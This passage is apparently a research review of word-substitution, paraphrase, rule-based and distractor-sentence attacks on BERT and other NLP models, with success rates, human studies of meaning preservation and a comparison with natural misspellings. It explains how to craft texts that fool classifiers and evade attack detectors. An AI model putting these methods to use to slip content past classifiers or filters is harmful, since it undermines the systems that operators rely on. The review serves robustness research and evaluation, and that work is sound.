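A fixed embedding gives a word the same neighbours in every sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", an attack that uses one might try replacing "poor" with "broke", a synonym of "poor" in a different sense. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) used this example in *BAE* to argue for taking candidate replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT is such a model before developers adapt it to a task such as sentiment classification.

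A masked language model predicts words that fit the context, but they needn't mean the same as the original. For "the food was ...", it may well predict "bad" where the original had "good". Garg and Ramakrishnan hide the word and take BERT's 50 most likely predictions, then discard those that are a different part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word visible when it collects suggestions from BERT. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, whereas a visible "cat" steers BERT towards related words. Leaving words visible is also faster, since one run of BERT gives suggestions for every position. For words that the tokeniser splits, the attack combines suggestions for the pieces and keeps the combinations that BERT ranks as most plausible. On sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove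 antonyms.

Li and colleagues compared this attack with the two earlier ones on fine-tuned BERT models. The table gives accuracy before and after each attack, with the average number of queries per text in brackets. The genetic attack's IMDB result is based on only 50 reviews.

| Texts (average length) | Before | Genetic search | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp business reviews (157 words) | 95.6% | 31.0% (6,137) | 6.6% (743) | 5.1% (273) |
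| IMDB film reviews (215 words) | 90.9% | 45.7% (6,493) | 13.6% (1,134) | 11.4% (454) |
| AG-News items (43 words) | 94.2% | 51% (3,495) | 12.5% (357) | 10.6% (213) |
| SNLI second sentences (8 words) | 89.4% | 14.7% (613) | 4.0% (60) | 7.4% (16) |

Attacking one IMDB review took 16 seconds with BERT-Attack, 42 seconds with TextFooler and 43 minutes with the genetic search. BERT-Attack did worse than TextFooler only on the SNLI sentences. Li and colleagues suspect that replacements based on context are less reliable in very short texts, where there is little context.

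The genetic search also had tighter limits, so the table doesn't show that it is a much worse search method. In *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that implements published attacks, the genetic search has eight candidates per word and can change at most 20% of the words. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates, and it changed an average of 22% of the words in the AG-News items.

BAE can also insert words. It places a mask beside an important word and uses BERT to fill it in. One such attack turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT labelled the new sentence negative, even though two of the three added words are positive.

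Inserting words as well as replacing them made the attack stronger. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 95% to 31% when the attack replaced words, 25% when it inserted them, and 12% when it did both at the same position. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 27% in the same test, so replacing words with a masked language model's suggestions was not enough to make a stronger attack on BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that words proposed by BERT may have little effect on a classifier built from BERT, because both models start from the same parameters.

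### Rewriting the whole sentence

Word substitution keeps the order and structure of a sentence. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) changed the structure in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. They trained a network that takes a sentence and a target structure, such as "an opening phrase, a comma, a subject, a verb phrase", and writes a paraphrase with that structure.

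Training such a network required millions of paraphrases with known structures. These came from a collection of more than 50 million English sentence pairs, made by machine-translating the Czech side of Czech-English texts into English. Each translation usually means roughly the same as the existing English sentence but may have a different structure. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, labelled the structure of each sentence. The attacker specifies only the top two levels of the structure and a second network fills in the rest, which keeps the method easy to use.

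The attack tries ten sentence structures, drawn at random from the 20 most common, and succeeds if the model makes a mistake on any of the paraphrases. It drops paraphrases that share too few words with the original or score too low on an automatic measure of similarity. One successful attack changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure".

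The attacks targeted LSTMs that process text in both directions. On SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the model's test accuracy was 83.1%, and the paraphrases broke 41.8% of a separate set of sentences. If accuracy on that set was about the same, the model classified only about 41% of the sentences correctly in both the original and every paraphrase. On SICK, which contains short sentence pairs for natural language inference, test accuracy was 82.1% and the paraphrases broke 33.8% of examples.

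Iyyer and colleagues compared this with back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into Czech and back. The program's ten most likely outputs broke about 20% of the examples in each collection. These outputs mostly swapped individual words and kept the sentence structure, which suggests that changing the structure exposed additional errors. But some of the restructured sentences lost part of their content. For example, a review that began "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" lost its first two adjectives. Crowd workers gave the original label to only about 77% of the successful paraphrases.

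### Rules that change many answers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for rewrites that make a model fail on many different texts. A developer can learn more from finding that a model fails when "What is" becomes "What's" than from a long list of separate failures.

Their method first finds paraphrases of individual sentences by translating them into French and Portuguese and back. The translation models give each paraphrase $x'$ of a sentence $x$ a probability, $P(x' \mid x)$. These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

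$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose one sentence has a single good paraphrase with probability 0.2, and another has ten equally good ones with probability 0.02 each. If the probabilities of reproducing the original sentences are 0.2 and 0.02 respectively, all eleven paraphrases score 1, because each is as probable as its original. The program keeps a paraphrase if its score exceeds a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set using crowd workers' judgements.

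The program then turns each paraphrase that fools the model into several candidate rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the rule could be "replace What with Which" or "replace What with Which before a noun". The first is too broad, because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program discards any rule that, according to the score, preserves the meaning in fewer than 90% of cases. It then repeatedly picks the remaining rule that adds the most new errors, so that the list doesn't contain several versions of the same rule. A person makes the final selection from this list.

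Many of the resulting rules describe ordinary writing. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a model that answers questions about images. None of its training questions began with "Which", and changing "What" to "Which" before a noun flipped 3.9% of its correct answers. Changing "color" to "colour" flipped 2.2%. Adding a second question mark flipped 3% of the correct answers from BiDAF, a model that finds answers in a paragraph. Changing "is" to "was" flipped 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct labels.

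Ribeiro and colleagues also had 26 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or language processing write rules, with immediate feedback from the model. The experts' rules flipped 3.0% of the image model's correct answers and 3.3% of the sentiment model's. The automatically generated rules that the same experts accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, which would lower the image model's accuracy from about 56% to 48% and the sentiment model's from about 78% to 69%.

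These losses are much smaller than those from TextFooler, but once the rules exist, the attacker can apply them to any text they fit without searching or querying the model. The rules therefore resemble a perturbation benchmark, except that a search chose them because they fool that model. The errors they cause are also easier to fix. After Ribeiro and colleagues added altered examples to the training data, the share of the image model's correct answers that the rules turned into errors fell from 12.6% to 1.4%.

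### Paraphrased questions

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, compared ordinary paraphrases with ones designed to mislead. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a passage from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit when the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

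For the ordinary paraphrases, Gan and Ng trained a network to reword a question using a suggested word or phrase, such as "inconsistent" for "incompatible". The suggestions came from a large database of paraphrases. They used an automatic score to remove rewordings that were too different from the original, and kept a question only if two human raters agreed that it meant the same. This process produced 1,062 questions and did not include checking whether a rewording fooled a model.

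The misleading set contains 56 questions that Gan and Ng wrote by hand. They looked for a wrong answer of the right type in the paragraph and reworded the question with words that appear near that answer. According to one paragraph, Doctor Who instalments "have been televised since 1963" and the series switched to high-definition filming in 2009. The model correctly answered 2009 when asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", but answered 1963 when asked "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?"

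| Model | F1, ordinary paraphrases | F1, misleading paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 → 87.6 | 89.3 → 63.2 |
| DrQA | 76.3 → 74.3 | 81.0 → 48.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 → 73.5 | 81.6 → 38.3 |

BERT lost about 3 points on ordinary paraphrases and 26 on misleading ones. The second figure is less precise because it comes from 56 questions, and it applies only to paragraphs that contain a tempting wrong answer. Still, Gan and Ng produced the large losses without a program that searches for wording that makes the model fail. They only had to know that these models tend to draw answers from passages that share words with the question.

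### Adding a sentence instead

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already exploited the same weakness without rewording the question or the paragraph. They added a sentence at the end that resembles an answer but is about something else.

For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program first replaces "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then picks a made-up answer of the same grammatical type, "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject sentences that would change the right answer. This leaves up to five versions, and the attack uses the one that produces the model's worst answer.

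Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model, still reduced the average to about 47. Most of the drop therefore came from the kind of sentence added, and the rest came from choosing the worst of five. In another version, the program searched for ten words to add, whether or not they were grammatical, and the average score of four models fell to 6.7.

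Jia and Liang point out that this is the opposite of the failure that synonym attacks exploit. Those attacks work when a model is so sensitive to wording that it changes its answer when "totally" becomes "fully". A model that accepts a sentence about NBC as the answer to a question about ABC isn't sensitive enough. Making a model less sensitive to wording could therefore protect it against synonym attacks but make it more likely to overlook differences that matter.

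Retraining BiDAF on such sentences raised its score under the attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but the repair was narrow. When Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different made-up answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, apparently because it had learned to ignore the paragraph's last sentence.

### What the attacks search and how they check meaning

| Attack | What it searches over | How it checks meaning |
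|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | Combinations of embedding neighbours | Distance between words, fit with the context |
| TextFooler | Up to 50 embedding neighbours per word, most important words first | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts at each position | Antonym dictionary for sentiment tasks, similarity threshold |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for a replaced or inserted position | Sentence similarity, and part of speech for replacements |
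| Iyyer and colleagues | Ten sentence structures | Shared words, paraphrase similarity |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Back-translations, then general rules | Translation score, then a person |
| Gan and Ng | No search against a model | Similarity score and two raters for the ordinary set; handwritten for the misleading set |
| Jia and Liang | Up to five added sentences | Changed details, then crowd workers |

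Attacks that query the model many times and rely on automatic checks reduce accuracy the most. Human checks are slower but catch errors that automatic checks miss. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, experts accepted on average fewer than 9 of the 20 rules for the image model, although all 20 had passed the automatic filter.

Accuracy after an attack also depends on the test's settings. On the same collection of review sentences, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' test, but from 85.3% to 30.7% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. The two teams trained separate classifiers and may have used different similarity thresholds, so the name of an attack doesn't fully describe the test a model faced.

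All these results are for models from 2020 or earlier, so they are not good estimates of how often a current model would fail. Candidates are also easier to produce now. Iyyer and colleagues needed tens of millions of sentence pairs to build their paraphraser, whereas a large language model can reword a sentence fluently from a one-line instruction. An attacker can put those rewordings through the same loop of filtering and querying, but still has to work out which of them keep the original answer.

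## Do the altered texts still mean the same to people?

An attack success rate is misleading if the edits change the right answer, because a model that changes its answer to match has made no error. Several teams have therefore asked people to read the altered texts. They found that word-substitution attacks often change the meaning but less often change the right answer, and that misspellings usually affect both less.

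### When a changed answer is not an error

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from natural language inference. Given "Two bearded men sit side by side", a model correctly labels "Two men are sitting down" as an entailment. When a program changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", the model correctly switches to "contradiction". But the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to compare sentences, gives the original and altered versions a similarity of 0.93. An attack that relied on this score would count the new label as a success, although only the similarity check was wrong.

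Such cases can make up a large part of an attack's results even if the check is rarely wrong, because the attack keeps only edits that change the model's answer. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of the edits that pass the check change the right answer, and that the model gives the new right answer in 90% of those cases. Suppose also that it errs on 1% of the other edits. Then 1.8% of all edits that pass change the model's answer correctly and 0.98% change it wrongly, so about 65% of the attack's reported successes are correct answers by the model. This share can be larger for better models, reaching about 95% if the model errs on only 0.1% of the other edits.

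*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures, but human raters judged that only 7% of its texts kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts came from attacks on a model that had already undergone adversarial training, which probably made it harder to fool with mild edits. The attack could also delete words, which may explain much of the nonsense.

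Morris was more optimistic. He compared a synonym attack on classifiers with one designed to get antonyms past the similarity check. The synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often at any given threshold, so he concluded that most reported adversarial examples may be real model errors. However, his antonym attack had to change at least three words, while an ordinary attack can change the correct label with one bad swap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how many of an ordinary attack's successes are real.

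### How people rated two attacks

Morris and colleagues asked people whether altered texts kept their meaning. They illustrate their four constraints on such texts with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the semantics constraint, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks grammaticality. Scrambling many of the letters breaks overlap, which limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks non-suspicion, because it looks out of place in a sonnet.

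Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack. For each attack and collection of reviews, they took 100 successful examples and showed ten crowd workers both versions of each, with the differences highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed.

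In one successful TextFooler attack, a review described a film as "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and the attack changed "hardly" to "just". BERT's prediction went from negative with 84% confidence to positive with 99.8% confidence. Many readers would probably also change their judgment of the review from negative to positive.

The team also ran LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, on both versions of each text. It found more errors in the altered version for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "A grates, lanky flick" for "A grating, emaciated flick". Judges shown a mix of original and altered review sentences could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

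Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler's examples kept their meaning, based on two judges who rated each altered sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording inflates the ratings, because people tend to call two passages similar when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed.

### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgements. Workers on average agreed that a swap kept the meaning when the two words had a similarity of at least 0.9 and the two passages at least 0.98. The team ran TextFooler's search again with these thresholds and rejected any edit in which LanguageTool found a new error. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from over 80% to under 20% on every collection:

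| Texts | TextFooler's settings | Stricter settings |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs (from more varied sources) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The average ratings for how well the altered text kept its original meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three sets of reviews, and judges could pick out the altered sentences only 58.8% of the time.

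The constraints affected the success rate far more than the search method did. On the single review sentences, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1% when both used loose constraints. With strict constraints, the rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from looser constraints, not from a better search.

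A threshold high enough to raise the average rating to 4 also rejects some good swaps, so the successes lost under the stricter settings were not necessarily all invalid. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make this criticism in *BERT is Robust!*, where they found that people accepted a number of swaps with lower similarity scores.

Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in TextFooler's sentence check. Jin and colleagues say the check compares each new version with the original sentence, but their algorithm compares it with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues made the attack compare every version with the original, without changing the thresholds, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG-News and from 90% to 49% on short Yelp reviews.

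Their own estimate of valid attacks is much lower than either of these figures. They showed crowd workers individual swaps with a few words of context and asked whether each preserved the meaning. The average rating was "somewhat agree" or better for only 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 3% of BAE's. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid. If a share $p$ of swaps is valid and the swaps are independent, a text with $k$ swaps is valid with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.24$, that is 24% for one swap, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of swaps in each attack, they estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's were valid.

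This calculation underestimates the number of valid texts if good swaps tend to occur in the same texts. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too high, because people are less likely to accept a text as more of its words change. A more important limit is that they measured whether texts kept their meaning, and a text can lose much of its meaning and still have the same sentiment label.

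### Why automatic checks miss bad swaps

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the problem to the lists of candidate words and the filters. They began with PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. "Recommend" can mean "praise", as in "I highly recommend it", or "urge", as in "I recommend staying at home". PWWS combines the synonyms for every sense, so it may change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG-News items, only 20.2% received a synonym for the right sense, and 75.4% one for a different sense.

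The other sources of candidates contained even fewer synonyms. Of 30 neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding, on average 0.22 were WordNet synonyms for the right sense of the word, and about one was a synonym for another sense. BERT's suggestions contained fewer synonyms still and occasionally included antonyms. These counts probably understate how many candidates were usable, because WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement and Chiang and Lee didn't have people judge the remaining words.

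The filters then have to remove nearly everything, and they can't. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items with synonyms, antonyms or random words and measured the similarity to the original with the Universal Sentence Encoder. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even when up to ten words were replaced with random common ones, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. The encoder's score mostly reflects how many words two passages share. Requiring a minimum similarity between individual words works better against antonyms and unrelated words, but it can't reliably separate the right sense of a word from the wrong one. It also favours other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", which usually make the sentence ungrammatical.

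The grammar checker LanguageTool misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per item. In the stricter attack that Morris and colleagues built, the share of examples in which LanguageTool found new grammar errors fell to zero. But Chiang and Lee found that the attack often swapped in wrong verb forms that the tool had missed.

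### Whether the label survives

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, and asked 378 people about the label as well as the meaning. They used nine word-substitution attacks on models that classify film and business reviews, and chose texts of up to 50 words. Each participant read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, labelled each as positive or negative, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. The table shows five of the attacks, including a later, faster version of the genetic attack.

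| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers said "computer-altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Readers gave 28% of the altered texts the wrong label, but they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler and the genetic attack, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. Readers did little better than guessing on BAE's texts. These texts looked less suspicious than most, probably because BAE's words fit the context.

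The same readers gave TextFooler's texts only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, but they usually still saw the original sentiment. For example, "a riveting story" and "a scintillating story" don't mean quite the same thing, but a model that calls the second one negative is wrong. Most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews therefore seem to be real errors by the model, even if few of its texts are faithful paraphrases. However, Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced small and large edits, so the percentages don't show what a typical run of each attack would produce.

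Readers also spotted many of the edits. In texts they suspected, they identified 45% of the altered words, and 52% when told how many words had changed. This matters if a real attacker has to go unnoticed, but it doesn't affect whether the model made an error.

### A stricter success rate

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, proposed a new formula for the success rate, as part of a wider set of robustness tests. Let $C$ be the texts that the model originally got right, $x'$ the attack's version of a text $x$, $y$ the right answer for $x$, and $y'$ the right answer for $x'$. Their success rate is

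$$\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \mathbb{1}[f(x') \neq y]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{1}[y' = y]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{1}[\text{a detector accepts } x']$$

The usual success rate is based only on the first condition. The second condition is that the right answer stays the same, and the third is that the text gets past a classifier trained to recognise attacks.

Gupta and colleagues ran five attacks on 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 100 texts each from MNLI and AG-News. They used GPT-4 to determine the right answer for each altered text. On MNLI, three of the five attacks changed the right answer for about 40% of texts on average, and BAE changed it more often. On AG-News, the figure ranged from 11% to 32%. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, on MNLI fell from 94.9% under the usual formula to 6% under their new one.

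Most of that fall probably has nothing to do with meaning. If TextFooler changed the right answer for 40% of texts, the second condition could lower its success rate by at most 40 points, to about 55%. The detector would have to account for the other 49 points. Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's own edits, and the attack never had to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector could query it alongside the model and search for a text that got past both. The 6% is therefore the success rate for an attacker who doesn't know about the detector.

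The 40% figure depends on GPT-4's judgements, which Gupta and colleagues estimate are wrong 10 to 20% of the time. These errors inflate the figure, because GPT-4 can mistake an unchanged answer for a changed one. If the errors are random and split evenly between the two wrong labels, the true rate would still be about 35% with 10% errors and 29% with 20% errors.

One of the researchers also checked some of the texts by hand and marked 35% of TextFooler's MNLI examples as invalid, either because they made no sense or because it was impossible to choose between two labels. The estimate of GPT-4's error rate excludes these texts, so GPT-4's labels for them may be even less reliable.

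Word swaps seem to change the right answer more often in natural language inference than in sentiment classification. A review usually has several words that show the writer's opinion, whereas changing "men" to "brothers" can turn an entailment into a neutral pair. An attack's success rate on MNLI therefore needs more checking than one on film reviews.

### Attacks that still work

With the stricter filtering settings of Morris and colleagues, between 5% and 15% of attacks still succeeded. In one, BERT changed its label from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films". Both versions give the reader the same advice, so the positive label is wrong.

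Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, ran 14 attack methods on a standard group of language tasks and kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label. Only about 10% of the examples passed. The researchers had already discarded examples that didn't fool all three of their models, which may have raised the share of texts whose right answer had changed. The average score of ELECTRA, a strong model at the time, fell from 93.2 on the ordinary tasks to 41.7 on the final collection. This is evidence that valid attacks exist, but not of how common they are, because the examples were selected for fooling similar models.

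People can also find word swaps that fool a classifier. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants swapped words while watching a classifier's output, and changed its label in about half of their attempts. They needed about 11 queries on average, while some programs need thousands. But their texts were no more natural or grammatical than the programs' texts, which suggests that some of the awkwardness comes from replacing single words rather than from poor software. A language model can produce smoother edits. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), two human evaluators and GPT-4 compared a language model's examples with those from TextFooler and BAE, and chose the language model's as the most natural more than half the time.

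Word swaps can change a text's meaning even when they aren't chosen by an adversarial search. *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes altered versions of test questions, had a language model judge whether its edits kept the meaning. The judge accepted every formatting change but only 74% of word-level changes.

Misspellings usually preserve meaning better than synonym swaps do, because readers can often work out the original word. Gupta and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 17% of DeepWordBug's MNLI examples were invalid, about half of TextFooler's rate. On AG-News, the rates were 4% for DeepWordBug and 12% for TextFooler. *PromptRobust* (2023) attacked the instructions given to a model, and five volunteers judged that at least 85% of the altered instructions kept their meaning, including ones with errors such as "grammXatically". Heavy misspelling can still make a text unreadable.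 *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) found that both aggressive character edits and synonym swaps sometimes damaged the meaning of programming tasks.

Misspellings are also much easier to notice than synonyms. Dyrmishi and colleagues left character attacks out of their study for that reason, and because a spell checker can often undo them.

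## How do an attacker's edits differ from the way people write?

An attacker's program picks edits because they make a particular model fail. People misspell words because a finger slips, because they write what they hear or because they never learned the spelling, and none of this depends on the model that will process the text. A program and a person can make the same edit, such as dropping a letter or swapping two, but they tend to change different letters. Some writers also make far more errors than others. The random typos in a perturbation benchmark differ from both an attacker's edits and people's own errors.

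| | Attack | Random typos in a benchmark | People's writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the edit? | A search | A fixed rule | Slips, sound, knowledge, habit or style |
| Does it depend on the model? | Yes | No | No, unless the writer is trying to evade a filter |
| How many edits, and where? | Usually few, in words that matter to the answer | A set rate, at random places | From none to many, depending on the writer and the setting |
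| Do they repeat across one writer's texts? | Only if they keep working | No | Often |
| Who is meant to understand the text? | The reader but not the model | Both | Usually both |

### Which errors people make

Linguists separate errors, which come from not knowing the right form, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness, as Sperduti and Moreo (2025) explain in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*. Typo generators mostly imitate mistakes, but many misspellings are errors, so the writer would spell the word the same way again.

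Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, examined about 40 German misspellings from Wikipedia corrections and learners' texts. They attributed 34% to the way words sound, such as "Tud" for "Tut" (German speakers pronounce a final "d" as "t"), and 32% to missing letters, such as "sebst" for "selbst". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and added letters. With so few examples, each percentage could be off by about 15 points. The mix of errors also depends on the language and the writers. In French Wikipedia corrections, most errors were wrong accents, words that sound like the right one, and wrong verb endings. Learners of Czech also confused "z" with "s", used the wrong case endings and wrote colloquial forms.

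Ebrahimi and colleagues, who attacked translation models, sorted the errors in the same collections by form. Four simple operations (replacing, inserting, deleting or swapping characters) accounted for 64% of the Czech errors, 80% of the German ones and 70% of the French ones. Swaps were the rarest of the four in all three languages, although typo generators commonly use them.

Belinkov and Bisk concluded that artificial noise misses the most common human errors, while these figures suggest that simple edits can reproduce most of them. Both can be right, because a human error can be a simple edit and still have a cause that a random program ignores. "Tud" differs from "Tut" by one replaced letter. A program that replaces a random letter of "Tut" with another of the alphabet's 26 letters will produce "Tud" once in 75 tries on average. A program that uses only neighbouring keys will never produce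 it, since "d" is not next to "t". Pruthi and colleagues' attack would also miss it, because it doesn't change short words or last letters. A model could therefore handle every edit that such an attack allows and still fail on a common spelling error.

Some human errors produce another real word, as in the German example "zieht" ("pulls") for "sieht" ("sees"). Like HotFlip, the translation attack rejects such edits, because a model that translates "nackt" as "naked" is right even if the original word was "Nacht" ("night"). This rule is sensible for an attack, but it excludes errors that people often make.

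Human errors can also be hard to correct automatically. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with human errors through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and then translated the result with Google Translate. For French, the correction raised the BLEU score from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 for clean text. For Czech, it lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, and the checker often listed many possible word forms. These figures are for the tools available at the time.

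### Collections of human errors

Most collections of human errors come from writing other than chatbot messages. Wikipedia corrections cover only errors that someone published and someone later noticed, so they leave out the errors writers fixed while typing. Learners' essays come from people who are still studying the language. Sperduti and Moreo know of only one public research dataset of misspellings in their original context, MTNT, which contains about 75,000 items from Reddit. Misspellings are fairly rare in real text, so researchers build such datasets by scanning a lot of text and keeping the parts that contain them. These datasets therefore show what errors look like but exaggerate how common they are.

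Researchers more often insert recorded misspellings into clean text. Sperduti and Moreo call the result "hybrid", because people made the errors but a program placed them. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, which changed 40% of the words in their German test set and 51% in the Czech one. Hardly anyone would make all of those errors in one text, even though each misspelling was real.

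### Errors that repeat

Sperduti and Moreo describe 2007 experiments in which Agarwal and colleagues studied call-centre logs, emails and text messages. Agarwal and colleagues found that people used the same abbreviations consistently and that some writers repeated the same errors. Their text classifiers also handled these messages better than text with artificial misspellings. One likely reason is that a model can learn a misspelling much as it learns any other word, but only if the misspelling appears often enough in its training data.

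Repetition also affects who gets the wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 people each send a service 50 messages, and misspellings cause 2% of the answers to be wrong. If the errors are random, each person gets about one wrong answer. But if the errors come from 20 people who habitually misspell an important word, those 20 might get 50 wrong answers each and everyone else none. Both cases produce 1,000 wrong answers, so average-case accuracy is the same. However, retyping the message will probably fix a random typo, but it won't help people who misspell the word the same way each time.

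An attack searches each text separately, so it can show that nearly every text has some damaging misspelling, but not whether any group of writers tends to make those misspellings.

### Variation that is not error

Many differences in writing are not errors. "Labour" is correct in Britain and "labor" in the United States, and a model should handle both. The image model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested sometimes failed on "colour". Sperduti and Moreo note that sociolinguists prefer the term "spelling variation", because people may choose a spelling to show where they come from or which group they belong to.

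People on social media also lengthen words for emphasis, as in "goooood". Edit distance counts this as several insertions, but the lengthening is a useful signal for a sentiment classifier. Nguyen and Grieve, whose work the survey covers, found that even models not designed for such spellings could partly interpret them. They suggest that deliberate variations are easier for a model than accidental ones because writers use them consistently.

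Second-language writing can differ from the usual benchmark English in its articles, word order and word choice as well as its spelling. A typo attack can't produce most of these differences, and a word-substitution attack usually keeps the sentence structure. Some differences also help software identify an author. "De" for "the", for example, is typical of native Spanish speakers. A program that "corrects" a text before the model processes it would remove such clues, along with any dialect that a translator might want to preserve.

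With variation such as dialect, the writer often didn't start from a clean version of the text. Someone building a benchmark can rewrite a standard sentence in another dialect, but a person who speaks that dialect may have phrased the whole message differently.

### What choosing the edit adds

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much an attacker gains by choosing the replacement. They selected random token positions in Wikipedia passages. At each position, a HotFlip-style attack used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried each one and kept the one that made the text least probable under the model. For comparison, they also tried a random token in the same position.

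The attack's chosen replacements did more damage than random ones on all six models, which were four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The measure of damage was the average negative log-likelihood per token, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. For the smallest GPT-2, this was 3.92 on clean text. With up to 5% of the tokens changed, it rose to 4.81 for random replacements and 5.38 for chosen ones, an increase about 1.6 times as large. The positions were random in both cases, so this difference comes only from choosing the replacements. An attacker who also targeted the most important words could probably do more damage.

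However, the number of edits can matter more than how they are chosen. Keyboard typos in 5% of the characters raised the same measure to 5.91, more than the attack did by changing 5% of the tokens, and changed the model's continuation of the text about twice as much. The two rates are not comparable, because a 5% chance of a typo in each character affects about 23% of five-letter words. The likelihood measure also doesn't count errors, since a model can correctly find a random word improbable. The experiment shows that chosen edits disrupt these models more, but not how many extra wrong answers they would cause.

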